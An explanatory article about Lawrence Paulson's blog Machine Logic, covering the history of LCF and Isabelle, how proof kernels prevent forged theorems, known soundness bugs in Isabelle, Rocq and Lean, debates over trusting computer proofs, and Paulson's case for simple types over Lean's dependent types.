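# Lawrence Paulson's blog Machine Logic: its subjects, readers and arguments

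## What the blog is, who writes it and who reads it

Machine Logic is a blog about using computers to write and check logical proofs. Lawrence Paulson, an emeritus professor at the University of Cambridge, has written it since August 2021. Paulson created Isabelle, one of the main programs for this work, and has been in the field long enough to have known many of its founders. The posts include beginners' exercises, memoirs of the 1970s, and arguments about what counts as a proof and which software mathematicians should use.

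### What a proof assistant does

A proof assistant is a program that checks a proof step by step. A person or another program writes the proof in the assistant's own exact language, and writing a definition, theorem or proof in that language is called formalisation. In *Formalising Twenty-First Century Mathematics*, a talk for the London Mathematical Society, Paulson (2024) listed what a usable system contains besides the checker: an interface for building proofs interactively, automation, and libraries of undergraduate-level mathematics.

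In *Isabelle quick start guide*, Paulson (2024) gives a small example, a proof that neighbouring Fibonacci numbers have no common factor above 1. (In the Fibonacci sequence, each number is the sum of the two before it.) The user enters the definition and the claim, then asks for a proof by induction. Isabelle produces three cases, one for each line of the definition. The general-purpose tool `auto` proves the first two but fails on the third, which relies on the fact that anything dividing two neighbouring terms also divides their difference, the term before them. Paulson proves this case with Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that sends a goal to automatic provers and turns what they find into a proof Isabelle can check. He then tidies the proof, because he treats proofs like any other code and wants them to be readable and maintainable as well as correct.

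The user does not have to trust `auto` or Sledgehammer. Only the proof kernel, a small part of the system, can create theorems, so a mistake elsewhere may waste time but cannot let a false step through. In *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL*, Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel credit this idea to Robin Milner, the computer scientist behind Edinburgh LCF, a 1970s system.

The blog often discusses four proof assistants. Isabelle, usually as Isabelle/HOL, and John Harrison's HOL Light use higher-order logic, which builds on simple types such as numbers, truth values and functions. Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean use dependent types, which can depend on values, as in "lists of length n". Paulson prefers the simpler types, and much of the blog defends that preference.

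### From LCF to Isabelle

According to his CV, Paulson was an undergraduate at Caltech, where he attended lectures by the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn on AUTOMATH, a language for formal mathematics that dates from 1968. He then took a doctorate in compiler generation at Stanford. In *Memories*, Paulson (2022) dates the true start of his research career to 2 February 1982, when he landed at Heathrow to work on Edinburgh LCF under Milner and Mike Gordon.

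Edinburgh LCF was small, with under 10,000 lines of Lisp and about 1,500 of ML, the programming language Milner's team had designed for it. Its logic had symbols only for "for all", "and" and "implies". Paulson and Gérard Huet, of the French institute INRIA, rewrote the system. They took month-long turns with the source code, posting it to each other on magnetic tape. Their Cambridge LCF had a full set of logical symbols and ran ML much faster, but hardly anyone wanted it, because the theory it was built for had gone out of fashion. Gordon later built his hardware-verification system HOL88 on its code, and Huet used the code in early experiments that led to Coq.

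Isabelle, which followed in 1986, began as an attempt to implement Martin-Löf type theory, a logic in which proving that something exists means constructing it. In LCF, every inference rule was a pair of programs, one to run it forwards from premises to conclusion and one to run it backwards from a goal. In *How Isabelle emerged from the trends of the 1980s*, Paulson (2022) describes realising that higher-order unification, a matching algorithm he had learnt from Huet, made those programs unnecessary. A rule could be a piece of text that the system used in either direction. The kernel then needed only the machinery for joining rules together, and a user could add a new logic by typing in its symbols and rules. This is why the Isabelle project still describes the system as a "generic" proof assistant.

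Tobias Nipkow, in Munich, took a growing part in developing Isabelle from 1990, and he was mainly responsible for Isabelle/HOL, now the usual version. Paulson's best-known research, according to his university page, used Isabelle to verify cryptographic protocols. He retired from lecturing in 2024 but kept his college duties. He therefore wrote the first three years of the blog as a professor with a research group to publicise.

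### Purpose and contents

In the blog's opening post, *Welcome to Machine Logic!* (9 August), Paulson (2021) offered tutorials and overviews of published work and called the blog a "shop window" onto the literature of computational logic. He said Isabelle would get most of the attention because his group used it, but he welcomed guest posts "regardless of perspective".

The blog's aim has since become more partisan. Paulson now opens the home page with the practical success of formal verification (proving that hardware or software meets its specification) and names Amazon, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia as firms that depend on it. In *Why not just use Lean?*, from April 2026, Paulson (2026) tells readers who are free to choose their software that a key purpose of the blog is to give them "reasons to consider Isabelle".

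The archive falls roughly into four overlapping strands. The first is history and memoir, which includes the two 2022 posts on the origins of LCF and Isabelle, and *Memories* (Paulson, 11 January 2023), an account of artificial intelligence at Stanford in the 1970s. *Memories* compares two early theorem-proving programs. Logic Theorist, which many regard as the first AI program, proved 38 theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Two years later, Hao Wang's program proved more than 200 in under three minutes. Paulson suspects that Logic Theorist is better known because people saw it as a simulation of human thought, while Wang "merely used an algorithm".

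The second strand is practical advice on Isabelle, from a first Fibonacci example (13 October 2021) through "Getting started with Isabelle" (4 May 2022) to the quick start guide (20 December 2024). It includes the most substantial guest post, *Verifying distributed systems with Isabelle/HOL* (Kleppmann, 2022), published on 12 October 2022. The post shows how to prove things about programs that run on many machines over an unreliable network.

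In Martin Kleppmann's simple model, each machine has a private state. At each time step one machine handles one event, which can be a message arriving, a user making a request or a timer running out. A function takes the machine's identity, its state and the event, and returns a new state and a set of messages to send. A run of the system is a list of pairs, each giving a machine and an event. Kleppmann assumes only that any message a machine receives was sent to it earlier. The network may lose messages, reorder them or deliver them twice, and a crashed machine takes no further steps. To prove that a property always holds, the user shows that it holds for the empty list and that adding one more event never breaks it. Isabelle checks both parts, but the user must still find a property strong enough to be useful, which Kleppmann calls the real challenge. The method as he presents it covers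 safety (nothing bad happens). Proving that an algorithm eventually finishes would need further assumptions about which machines get to run.

A third subject is the philosophy of proof. By October 2025, Paulson had tagged fifteen posts "philosophy", including "Why are you being constructive?" (20 April 2022), "When is a computer proof a proof?" (9 August 2023) and "Most proofs are trivial" (15 October 2025).

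The fourth is commentary on where the field is going, such as "What is the point of formalising mathematics?" (22 June 2022) and the Lean post of 23 April 2026. "Everything you know is wrong" (20 September 2025) collects reversals of expert opinion. In the 1970s, AI researchers thought neural networks were worthless. A logic procedure called DPLL seemed equally dead, and some people laughed at attempts to revive it in the 1990s. DPLL now underlies powerful tools for verifying software, including some that Sledgehammer calls. Paulson concludes that almost nothing is settled for certain, which applies to his own most confident claims too.

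Anyone browsing the blog by tag will get a partial picture of it. Only three of the fifteen philosophy posts also appear in Paulson's list of "general" posts. His comments on language models appear in posts about other subjects. For example, his April 2026 post on Lean discusses proofs written with Claude, Anthropic's language model, but none of its six tags is for AI. The home page had no tag for AI or language models in January 2026. That means little by itself, because it had no tag for Lean either, and Paulson has posts under "Lean" going back to December 2021.

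### Fifty years of proof assistants

Paulson sets out to rebut the claim that science has stagnated for half a century in *50 years of proof assistants* (5 December 2025), the broadest piece of history on the blog. He attributes the claim to the investor Peter Thiel and assorted YouTube personalities. According to Paulson, they exempt computing but credit its advances to industrial research alone.

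Paulson starts his account in 1975, when Milner's team announced Edinburgh LCF. Ten years later, he had used Cambridge LCF to verify a unification algorithm. The proof took 36 inductions and seemed big at the time. But the system had no negative numbers or decimal notation, so nobody could write 2+2=4 in it. He writes that "we were a joke" to most computer scientists.

Hardware verification became a reality between 1985 and 1995, when HOL88 users verified a couple of production-ready chip designs. Isabelle/HOL was first released in 1991. Support for arithmetic still lagged, and Paulson is unsure whether Isabelle had negative numbers even by the end of the decade. He asks readers to help him remember.

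In 1994 Intel's Pentium chip turned out to make errors in division, and the recall cost the company nearly half a billion dollars. In response, John Harrison, then Gordon's doctoral student, decided to verify floating-point arithmetic. That required real numbers, and by June 1996 his thesis had formalised them along with limits, differentiation, integration and power series. By 2005 Georges Gonthier had formalised the Four Colour Theorem in Coq, ending doubts about a 1977 proof that relied on a lot of ad hoc computer code. Gordon and colleagues had also verified the ARM6 processor by then.

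Software verification caught up in the decade to 2015. The landmark was seL4, the first operating-system kernel with a formal proof that its code meets its specification. (Kernel here means the core of an operating system, not a proof kernel.) Its proofs now run to around a million lines of Isabelle/HOL. CompCert, a compiler for most of C, came with a proof that it translates programs faithfully.

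Over the last decade, mathematicians joined the field, which evidently surprised Paulson, and industrial projects grew larger. The day before he published the history, Amazon Web Services announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps customers' workloads apart on shared machines. The work had taken three years and 260,000 lines of Isabelle/HOL. Paulson worked on the project and admits he is biased. He expects formal verification to become ordinary by 2035.

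The post is a vivid and useful history but a weaker answer to Thiel. One thriving field refutes only the claim that no field has advanced, and by Paulson's account Thiel's side had already made an exception for computing. Proof assistants may be far from mainstream computing, as Paulson says, but they are still computer programs. He also chose his own field, which started without negative numbers and so had a lot of room to improve. A proper test would need some measure of progress and an earlier period to compare with. Paulson concedes that the post proves nothing about other sciences, then mentions Fermat's Last Theorem and the James Webb telescope to suggest that they have also advanced.

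By 1977 L. S. Jutting had used AUTOMATH to formalise a textbook construction of the real and complex numbers. In the later Lean post, Paulson says that nobody matched this for 20 years, despite huge gains in computing power. Faster machines therefore cannot explain everything that followed, which helps his case. But the delay is also awkward for him, because the field spent two of its five decades catching up with AUTOMATH, at least on the real numbers.

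The history is better evidence against the idea that industry did all the work. LCF, HOL and Isabelle were developed in universities. Intel's blunder provided a motive and Amazon later a large application, but the tools existed because academics had kept working on them when few people outside the field cared.

### Readers, intended and actual

The opening post assumed readers who already had some grasp of formal proof, perhaps from an undergraduate course, but the blog also has posts for beginners and for experienced users. Paulson has tagged eleven posts "newbies", and he wrote the quick start guide because people keep asking him how to begin. In it he admits that his first Fibonacci post was not really for beginners, because the polished proofs hid the trial and error. Posts such as "Type classes versus locales" (23 March 2022), which he lists under "Isabelle", are for established users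 and would mean little to anyone else. For mathematicians there are formalised proofs about irrational numbers and Ramsey theory, and for programmers there are Kleppmann's post and two on cryptographic protocols from the same autumn.

Paulson gives no visitor numbers, so it is hard to say how many of these people read the blog. He got the idea of blogging from Kevin Buzzard, the London mathematician whose campaign for Lean "recruited a veritable army". In the fifty-year history, Paulson says with disappointment that his own blog has not had the same impact, and asks, "Where are you guys?"

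The other evidence about readers is patchy. Kleppmann announced the guest post to his newsletter subscribers, which must have brought in some programmers, although they could also read the full text on his own site. The fifty-year history and the Lean post were both discussed on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, where commenters included Lean learners, an Agda user and people who had used Isabelle. Much of the Lean thread turned into an argument about classical and constructive logic. These are two of the blog's more provocative posts, so the people who discussed them are probably a poor guide to who reads its more routine posts, such as an exercise on binomial coefficients.

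Some readers know the field well. One objected that a history of fifty years of proof assistants should have included Mizar, which the commenter estimated had the largest library of theorems for about half of that period. Paulson also left Mizar out of his post on Lean, then added an apology for forgetting it "again" and promised that his next post would be about it.

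## Why and how far to trust a machine-checked proof

Like any large program, a proof assistant has bugs. Isabelle's main protection is its small proof kernel, which works well at preventing invalid logical steps. But the kernel cannot detect that a theorem states the wrong thing, and Paulson's posts on trust discuss that problem as much as they discuss the kernel.

### How the kernel prevents forgery

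Milner's design for the kernel needs a programming language with strict types, such as ML. The compiler works out the type of each value and rejects any program that uses a value of the wrong type. ML also has abstract types. Only functions chosen by the programmer who defines an abstract type can create its values. Milner made theorems an abstract type, `thm`, whose predefined values are the axioms of the logic and whose functions are the inference rules.

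One such rule is modus ponens: from "if A then B" and A, conclude B. In the kernel this is a function, `mp`, that takes two theorems and returns a third. Suppose the system already holds three theorems about the number 12:

- `th1`: 12 is divisible by 4
- `th2`: if 12 is divisible by 4, then 12 is even
- `th3`: if 12 is even, then 144 is even

To prove that 144 is even, the user first calls `mp th2 th1`. The function checks that `th2` has the form "if A then B" and that A is exactly the statement in `th1`. It then returns a new theorem, "12 is even", which the user can name `th4`. The call `mp th3 th4` returns "144 is even".

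Now suppose that someone writes a faulty tool or tries to cheat. The call `mp th3 th1` skips a step, so it fails, because "12 is divisible by 4" is not the statement "12 is even". Typing in "145 is even" and presenting it as a theorem fails too. A formula and a theorem have different types, and the kernel has no function that simply converts a formula into a theorem, so the compiler rejects the program before it runs. Even if a proof-finding tool is long and badly written, a chain of kernel calls must have produced any value of type `thm` that it returns.

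### Keeping the proof, or reading it

Edinburgh LCF kept theorems but discarded the steps of their proofs. Stanford LCF, Milner's earlier system, had stored whole proofs, which easily filled the memory of a shared machine that could address little more than a megabyte. In *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle (25 Years Later)*, slides for a Milner symposium, Paulson (2012) quotes the 1979 preface to Edinburgh LCF, which describes the space saved as an important practical gain.

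The alternative is to store a proof object, a complete record of the low-level steps, and have a separate small program check it. This is the de Bruijn criterion, and Rocq satisfies it. Someone who distrusts the proof assistant can write their own checker and then needs to trust only that checker and the logic. With the LCF architecture they have to trust the kernel, because a finished theorem comes with no proof object to check. In *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, Paulson (2022) still prefers Milner's LCF design, mostly because proof objects take up so much memory. Proofs have grown as fast as computers have, and he would rather use his 32 gigabytes to run six proof engines at once.

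Paulson also wants people to be able to read the proof. In a December 2016 mailing-list discussion with Makarius and Pollack, he pointed out that some mathematicians worry even about cosmic rays disrupting the computer. A verified prover running on a verified compiler would not reassure them, because to them it is just more code. A proof with its intermediate claims written out might reassure them, since they can check it by eye. Readers can also spot a wrong definition this way, because the steps then fail to follow the expected line of reasoning.

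Mark Adams, another participant, objected that legibility helps little when a step hides heavy automation, as in much of Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres. So legibility works best for proofs that a person could have written unaided, which are the ones where people need the computer least.

### Valid proofs of the wrong thing

In "Broken proofs and broken provers", from January 2026, Paulson discusses checked results that mislead. One example is a paper that assumed every z is nonzero. Its authors presumably meant some particular z, but the assumption also covers z = 0, which gives 0 ≠ 0, a contradiction.

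A proof that contains a contradiction can reach any conclusion. Suppose a theorem assumes that every z is nonzero, and let Q be any statement, such as "the moon is made of cheese". Since 0 = 0, the statement "0 = 0 or Q" is true. But applying the assumption to z = 0 gives "0 ≠ 0", which leaves Q. Each step is valid, so the kernel correctly accepts the proof. The resulting theorem, "if every z is nonzero, then Q", is true but useless. One precaution is to give at least one example that satisfies all of a theorem's assumptions.

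Wrong definitions do similar damage and are harder to spot. In the 2022 post, Paulson thinks the danger is smaller in mathematics, where the definitions mostly exist already, than in work on real systems. His "personal bugbear" is computer security, where he complains that researchers have often modelled protocols in dubious ways that favour the result they want, either a proof that the protocol is safe or a spurious attack on it.

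Isabelle/HOL's treatment of division by zero is a deliberate convention, though it looks like an error of this kind. In higher-order logic a function must return a value for every input of the right type, so Isabelle/HOL sets x/0 = 0. This causes no contradiction, because it only fills in a value that ordinary mathematics leaves undefined. It also simplifies some laws, such as (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c, which now holds for every c. The rule that x/x = 1 still needs the condition that x is not zero. But the convention can mislead people reading the results. For example, Isabelle can prove that some number x satisfies 1/x = 0, which a mathematician who has not heard of the convention would call false.

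A user can also mistake an unfinished proof for a finished one. Isabelle runs several threads at once. While one thread tries to prove a lemma, others carry on with the results that depend on it, assuming that the proof will succeed. If the proof goes into an endless loop, it neither succeeds nor reports failure, so the later results look fine although the lemma has not been proved. Running the whole development as a batch job exposes this, because the job cannot finish.

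### Soundness bugs

All of those problems can occur in a proof assistant that works perfectly. A soundness bug is worse because it is an error in the assistant itself that lets it accept a proof of a false statement. Paulson's January 2026 post lists cases in Isabelle from 2005, 2015 and 2025, and he admits to an error of his own in LCF.

Kunčar and Popescu (2019), in *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL*, describe defects that fit the first two dates. Both involve overloading, which lets one symbol have different definitions at different types, as "+" does for whole numbers and real numbers. Isabelle2005 hardly checked such definitions and accepted a pair that together made a truth value equal to its own negation.

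The later defect was subtler. A user could declare a truth value c without defining it, then define a type whose members are "true" and c. This type has one member if c is true and two if c is false. The user could then define c as the statement that the type does *not* have exactly one member, which makes c false if it is true and true if it is false. Isabelle accepted these definitions and then a proof of False from them. Kunčar and Popescu discovered this in 2014, along with a separate inconsistency in the check for circular definitions, and the developers added a correction to Isabelle2016.

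The inference rules were not at fault in either case. A kernel also has to check definitions, and if it accepts a circular one, the type `thm` gives no protection.

Paulson's list is also incomplete. In December 2016, Lammich (2016) reported in *Circular reasoning via multithreading seems too easy* that Isabelle would accept a theorem whose proof used the theorem itself. Lammich exploited the feature that lets one thread use a result before another has proved it. Unlike a looping proof, this one passed as a batch job. Lammich found it "a bit scary" that a first naive attempt had worked. In the same discussion, Makarius (2016) found the same behaviour as far back as Isabelle2013 and announced a change to the code two weeks after the report.

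Tobias Nipkow noted in the mailing-list discussion that Isabelle can produce proof objects too, and that rechecking the one for the circular proof fails. This is a point in favour of the de Bruijn criterion. Makarius was blunter, telling users that no LCF-style prover had ever been 100% correct.

Paulson compares Isabelle's record with those of Rocq and PVS, another proof assistant. There is little to count for PVS, where Kunčar and Popescu say only that proofs of False in early versions are "folklore". Rocq's developers keep a public list, Coq's *critical-bugs.md*. The copy supplied with version 8.20 goes back to version 8.0, about twenty years earlier. It lists 49 fixed bugs, 6 unfixed ones and 1 that was probably harmless. In one case, a faulty translation of names made True and False the same thing. The largest group, 19 of the 49, is in the code that decides by calculation whether two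 expressions are equal.

I don't think the counts of fifty-six and three or four are comparable, because they come from different kinds of record. Rocq's developers log bugs in the standalone checker, clashes between optional axioms and flaws that only a specially crafted file could exploit. Paulson was recalling notable cases, and he missed at least one. The list supports the more modest conclusion that soundness bugs occur regularly in Rocq. It also shows that a second checker is useful. Two of the unfixed bugs can hide an unsafe setting from the command that reports what a proof depends on. According to VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions omits unsafe universe checking*, one of them lets a false theorem pass that audit, but Rocq's standalone checker rejects the file.

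More bugs have turned up since Paulson wrote. In July 2026 Lean's developers (2026) fixed a kernel bug that a malicious program could use to prove anything. Days later, someone produced a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about a simple sequence of numbers. It exploited another kernel bug, which the developers fixed within an hour of the formal report, according to their account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. A bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem followed in September. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traced it to a function for cutting up text, outside the kernel. In August, Vasilev (2026) filed a report of a new inconsistency in Rocq, *CVE-2026-72705 rocq*, for the Linux distribution Fedora.

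Language models helped find all three Lean bugs. Rocq's developers describe several of Rocq's bugs as unlikely to arise by chance, which is reassuring about proofs from honest users but much less so about proofs from people or programs looking for a loophole.

### Do proofs need readers?

The best-known attack on program verification, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979), argued that verification was bound to fail because it rested on a misunderstanding of what makes people believe a proof. The argument had little to do with bugs in provers.

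They start from how mathematicians work. A mathematician explains a new proof to colleagues, circulates a draft and sends it to a journal. Readers put the argument in their own terms, generalise it and use it elsewhere. Confidence in the proof grows through this process, and formal logic has almost no part in it. Paulson accepts much of this picture. In *When is a computer proof a proof?* (2023), he says that mathematics now requires trusting tens of thousands of pages of other people's work, and asks why one should not trust some software as well.

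Both sides cite the same five footnotes, from a book by the set theorist Thomas Jech, as evidence of how well the social process works. De Millo and colleagues take them as showing that mathematicians correct one another, and Paulson takes them as showing why mathematics needs mechanical checking. Three of the footnotes concern results that other work contradicted, at least one of which its author had already withdrawn. Another concerns a method that looked unsatisfactory and never appeared in print, and the remaining one records a counterexample to a conjecture, which is not an error in a proof. The footnotes show that experts announce false results and that other experts sometimes catch them, but they cannot show how many errors survive, because undiscovered errors cannot be recorded.

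Another story in the 1979 paper supports Paulson's case better. An American and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about a homotopy group, an object from topology. They exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. A third group then obtained the American answer, and the Japanese group withdrew to think again. The social process had indicated which result was probably right, but nobody had found the faulty step, which is something a proof assistant is good at finding.

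De Millo and colleagues next argue that verifications can never go through this process, because they are long, shallow and dull. Nobody will sketch one on a napkin or explain it to a colleague in the hall, so people must either believe it blindly or not at all. Paulson answers that formal proofs can be legible, but he admits in the 2023 post that the great majority are not. A better reply is that people don't need to read every step if they have good reason to trust the checker. Experts study kernels, attack them and publish the faults, which is a social process too. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, similarly accept that proof is social and deny that formal verification conflicts with this.

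De Millo and colleagues also argued that success with small algorithms would not carry over to working software, because real specifications are enormous and change daily, and a one-line change to a program may make its proof worthless. They predicted that a verifier given a real program would never return the message "VERIFIED". The verification of seL4 and Amazon's isolation engine has refuted that prediction. Their worry about cost was better founded. In *A Polemical Overreach?*, Lipton (2019) agreed with Harry Lewis, a Harvard colleague, that formal verification of large software systems was still rare.

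The hardest of their premises to answer is the last, that no formal proof can bridge the gap between what people want from a program, which is informal, and the program, which is formal. Lipton still asks, "Who proves that the specification is correct?" Paulson does not claim that anyone can, and in the 2022 post he calls the fit between a formal definition and real-world constraints "inherently imprecise". The disagreement is about what follows from the gap. Leslie Lamport, who replied to the paper in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979), says it made excellent observations and reached some wrong conclusions. That seems right to me. The gap is a reason to examine specifications carefully, but it doesn't make a proof about the program worthless.

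### Proofs too large to survey

Some proofs can't be checked by reading, however legible their style. Paulson's 2023 post begins with the four colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 with a program that checked 1,936 configurations. Critics worried about errors in the code, but nobody seemed bothered that the proof also involved checking about ten thousand cases by hand, much of it done by Appel's 13-year-old daughter.

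Paulson takes three criteria for a proof from a paper by the philosopher Katia Parshina: it should be convincing, surveyable (a person can take it in) and formalisable. A legible formal proof meets all three, but the solution to the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem does not. It shows that however one colours the whole numbers red and blue, some three of the same colour satisfy a² + b² = c². An automatic logic solver produced the proof, which takes up 200 terabytes, so people can inspect small samples of it at most.

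His favourite example is the projective plane of order 10. This would be an arrangement of 111 points and 111 lines in which every line has 11 points and any two points share exactly one line. A 111-by-111 table of zeros and ones could represent it, so the search for one is finite but huge. In 1989 a computer search found that no such plane exists, and a logic solver has since confirmed the result. The result is important in combinatorics, so mathematicians can't dismiss it as they might a claim about the millionth digit of pi.

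Paulson concludes that "we have to take this proof at least somewhat on faith", but he denies that this makes mathematics an experimental science. He notes that calculations had long supported the Riemann hypothesis and nobody accepted them as a proof. The distinction holds, though perhaps less clearly than he suggests. An exhaustive search covers every case, unlike a numerical survey, but a person's confidence that the search ran correctly still rests on evidence about software and machines. Repeating the search with different software therefore adds to that confidence, even when the logic of the first proof was complete.

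### What the model leaves out

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that program verification was impossible in principle. He reasoned that a theorem is about a mathematical object, while a program runs on a physical machine, so no theorem can guarantee what the machine will do. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) agrees that theorems are about models, but replies that the theorems of physics are too, and they are good enough to land people on the moon. He thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who claims that verification makes testing unnecessary.

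Paulson asked Gerwin Klein, who works on the verified operating-system kernel seL4, what was left to test. Klein listed code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations it does not cover, speed, and how the kernel works with other software. The team also tests verified code to confirm that it does what they intended. *Program verification is not all-or-nothing* (Paulson, 2025) turns this into a general rule that testing verified code tests the model.

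He also says that bugs are not found in the verified parts. An informal report from a project's own developers would be weak support for such a strong claim. The Csmith study, which a reader quotes under Lipton's post, is better evidence. It tested compilers on randomly generated C programs and found faults in every compiler it tried. After about six CPU-years of testing CompCert, it had found no wrong-code errors in the verified middle section.

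What a proof leaves out depends partly on money. The seL4 team lists assembly code and the code that starts the machine among its assumptions, and Paulson says that both could be verified at a price. More spending would not close other gaps. Proofs about security protocols such as TLS, which protects web traffic, assume that the encryption is unbreakable, and nobody knows how to prove that it is. Hardware proofs have the same problem. Avra Cohn, who worked on the proof of the VIPER microprocessor, warned that others were overselling it. The proof stopped short of the lowest level of the design and did not cover start-up. Engineers could have filled both gaps, but the proof would still not have covered overheating, because the model treats the chip as a purely digital device.

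## The case for Isabelle over dependent types and Lean

Paulson prefers Isabelle partly for its logic. *Why don't you use dependent types?* (Paulson, 2025) explains why he gave up dependent types after years of working with them. His April 2026 post extends the argument to Lean, the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians.

Paulson makes four claims in the two posts: proof objects are unnecessary and use a lot of computing resources, simple types are enough for most mathematics, automation and readability matter more than a richer logic, and a field should not adopt an approach just because it is popular. Many Lean users accept some of these claims and reject others.

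### When n+1 and 1+n give different types

In a system with simple types, a list of numbers has the type "list of numbers", whatever its length, and users can prove things about the length. A dependent type can include the length, as in Vec(n), the type of lists with exactly n entries. A function that returns the first entry can then require an input of type Vec(n+1), and the type checker will reject any attempt to apply it to an empty list.

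The trouble starts when a user has a list of type Vec(1+n) and wants its first entry. The checker has to establish that 1+n is the same as n+1, and it does this only by unfolding definitions. A typical definition of addition has two clauses, where S(k) means the number after k:

- m + 0 = m
- m + S(k) = S(m + k)

Since 1 is S(0), the expression n+1 unfolds to S(n+0) and then to S(n). But 1+n does not unfold, because n is a variable and neither clause applies to it. The two expressions differ, so the checker rejects the list. A particular number causes no problem, since 3+1 and 1+3 both unfold to 4.

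The user can prove by induction that n+1 = 1+n and use the proof to convert the list to the other type. But the conversion becomes part of the expression, and the user has to deal with it in later proofs. With simple types no conversion is needed, because both lists have the same type and the equation is an ordinary fact about their lengths.

A checker that accepted every provable equation would avoid this, but no program can decide in general whether two expressions are provably equal. Early dependent type theories allowed type checking that might never finish. Around 1990, by Paulson's account, the consensus moved to the restricted equality described here, known as definitional or intensional equality. He complains that even this equality requires heavy computation. It is also hard to implement correctly, as Rocq's list of soundness bugs shows.

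Paulson had spent several years on Martin-Löf type theory, including a whole year of hand derivations for one paper, and he says the change wrecked most of that work. He had also tired of what he saw as a cult of personality around Per Martin-Löf. So he knows dependent types well and has a grievance, but neither fact is much evidence about Lean, which appeared more than twenty years later.

He also cites AUTOMATH, which dates from 1968, to counter the boast that Lean made formalised mathematics possible. He believes that people could have done almost all of today's formalisations in AUTOMATH, despite its horrible notation and complete lack of automation. This is a fair point about history, but it doesn't support the case for simple types, because AUTOMATH had dependent types.

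### The cost of proof objects

In Lean and Rocq, a proof is an expression, called a proof object, whose type is the proposition it proves. The system checks the proof by checking that the expression has that type. Paulson argues that Milner's LCF design made proof objects unnecessary fifty years ago. He adds that Lean and Rocq treat all proofs of a proposition as equal, so nothing later can depend on what a proof object contains. He calls it "nuts" to spend tens of megabytes on "giant terms that denote nothing".

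On Hacker News, a commenter called nrds objected that Paulson had misunderstood Lean. If the proof of theorem B uses theorem A, B's proof object refers to A by name and does not include A's proof, which the kernel never needs again after checking it. Lean therefore does not carry one ever-growing proof object. Another commenter concluded that the LCF design saves only a constant factor, which mattered more in the 1980s.

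The *Frequently Asked Questions* of Lean FRO, the non-profit organisation that develops Lean, supports most of this. Importing a library usually does not load the proof objects of its theorems, and developers can distribute the library without them. But Lean still builds a full object for each new theorem, so Paulson is right that proof objects use resources. In his post he says only that Lean keeps the objects, not that it carries a single huge one forward. Measurements could settle this technical disagreement, but neither side gives any. One commenter who had worked with Isabelle thought the complaint was a bit of a joke, given how much memory Isabelle uses.

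Paulson is right that a proof assistant can do without proof objects, but the objects that take up space in Lean are also useful. Separate programs such as Nanoda, written in Rust, can recheck Lean users' proofs, and this kind of check has already caught bad proofs in Isabelle and Rocq. Other programs can use the objects too. For example, a tool in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, turns a theorem about multiplication into one about addition by translating its proof.

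### What the kernel has to contain

Paulson also objects to the size of the logic in dependent type theories. Higher-order logic starts from a few axioms, and Isabelle/HOL builds recursive functions, inductive definitions and much else from them, so a mistake in the code that does this cannot produce a false theorem. In *Formalising Mathematics In Simple Type Theory*, Paulson (2018) says that dependent type theories generally provide such features by extending the calculus. The kernel then has to implement them, and users have to trust that code. But deriving the basic constructions from axioms takes more than 10,000 lines of proof, even in the minimalist HOL Light.

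This is truer of Rocq than of Lean. Rocq's kernel checks whether recursive functions terminate. Lean's kernel accepts only a basic form of recursion, which for whole numbers means giving a value at zero and a rule for getting from n to n+1. Code outside the kernel translates other recursive definitions into that form. Inductive types, however, are built into Lean's logic.

A simple logic is easier to trust only as long as its developers keep it simple, and Isabelle/HOL has its own extension, type classes, which attach operations and laws to types. Type classes rely on overloading, the feature behind the two inconsistencies that Kunčar and Popescu described.

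### What ALEXANDRIA formalised

Paulson's main evidence that simple types are enough is ALEXANDRIA, a six-year project he ran at Cambridge from September 2017, funded by the European Research Council. He hired mathematicians who had never used Isabelle and asked them to formalise advanced material, expecting them to reach mathematics that simple types couldn't handle.

He was particularly afraid of field extensions, which add a root of a polynomial to a field, as when adding i to the real numbers gives the complex numbers. In the first year the team proved that every field has an algebraically closed extension. The proof takes an infinite series of such steps, and nobody had done it in a proof assistant before. Later, in under six months, they proved Roth's theorem, that any sufficiently dense set of whole numbers contains three evenly spaced members. According to CORDIS, the EU's research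 database, the project contributed 32 entries to Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs.

Paulson (2023) reports in *Large-Scale Formal Proof for the Working Mathematician* that the team formalised everything it set out to. Errors and gaps in the published proofs caused more difficulty than the logic did. One paper justified multiplying some probabilities by stating that they were clearly independent, although the multiplication rule is the definition of independence.

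The hardest test was schemes, basic objects of modern algebraic geometry. Kevin Buzzard had publicly doubted that Isabelle/HOL could handle them. A scheme includes a sheaf, which assigns a ring F(U), a system with addition and multiplication, to each open set U of a space. The natural approach in Lean is to make each F(U) a type that depends on U. In *Simple Type Theory is not too Simple* (2021), Bordg, Paulson and Li instead put the elements of all the rings into one type and made each F(U) a set within it. They gathered the operations and laws into a locale, Isabelle's device for naming some objects together with assumptions about them.

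With this design, if U and V are the same open set, F(U) and F(V) are the same set and nobody has to convert between them. Buzzard's group had to throw away its first Lean definition of schemes because equal indices did not give interchangeable types. The Isabelle version took 7,300 lines and reached the same benchmark theorem as the Lean one. Paulson says the trick is "to stop forcing everything to be a type". The drawback is that Isabelle's type classes help less with abstract groups and rings, because the user has to specify the set of elements explicitly.

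### De Moura's reply

Leonardo de Moura created Lean in 2013 and is chief architect of the Lean FRO. In *Proof Assistants in the Age of AI* (February 2026), he accepted that one can in principle formalise any mathematics in any sufficiently expressive system, just as one can implement any program on a Turing machine. He cares about whether the work is feasible in practice, in a library that grows to hundreds of thousands of theorems. He thinks dependent types are what make abstract algebra and algebraic geometry practical "without drowning in encoding overhead".

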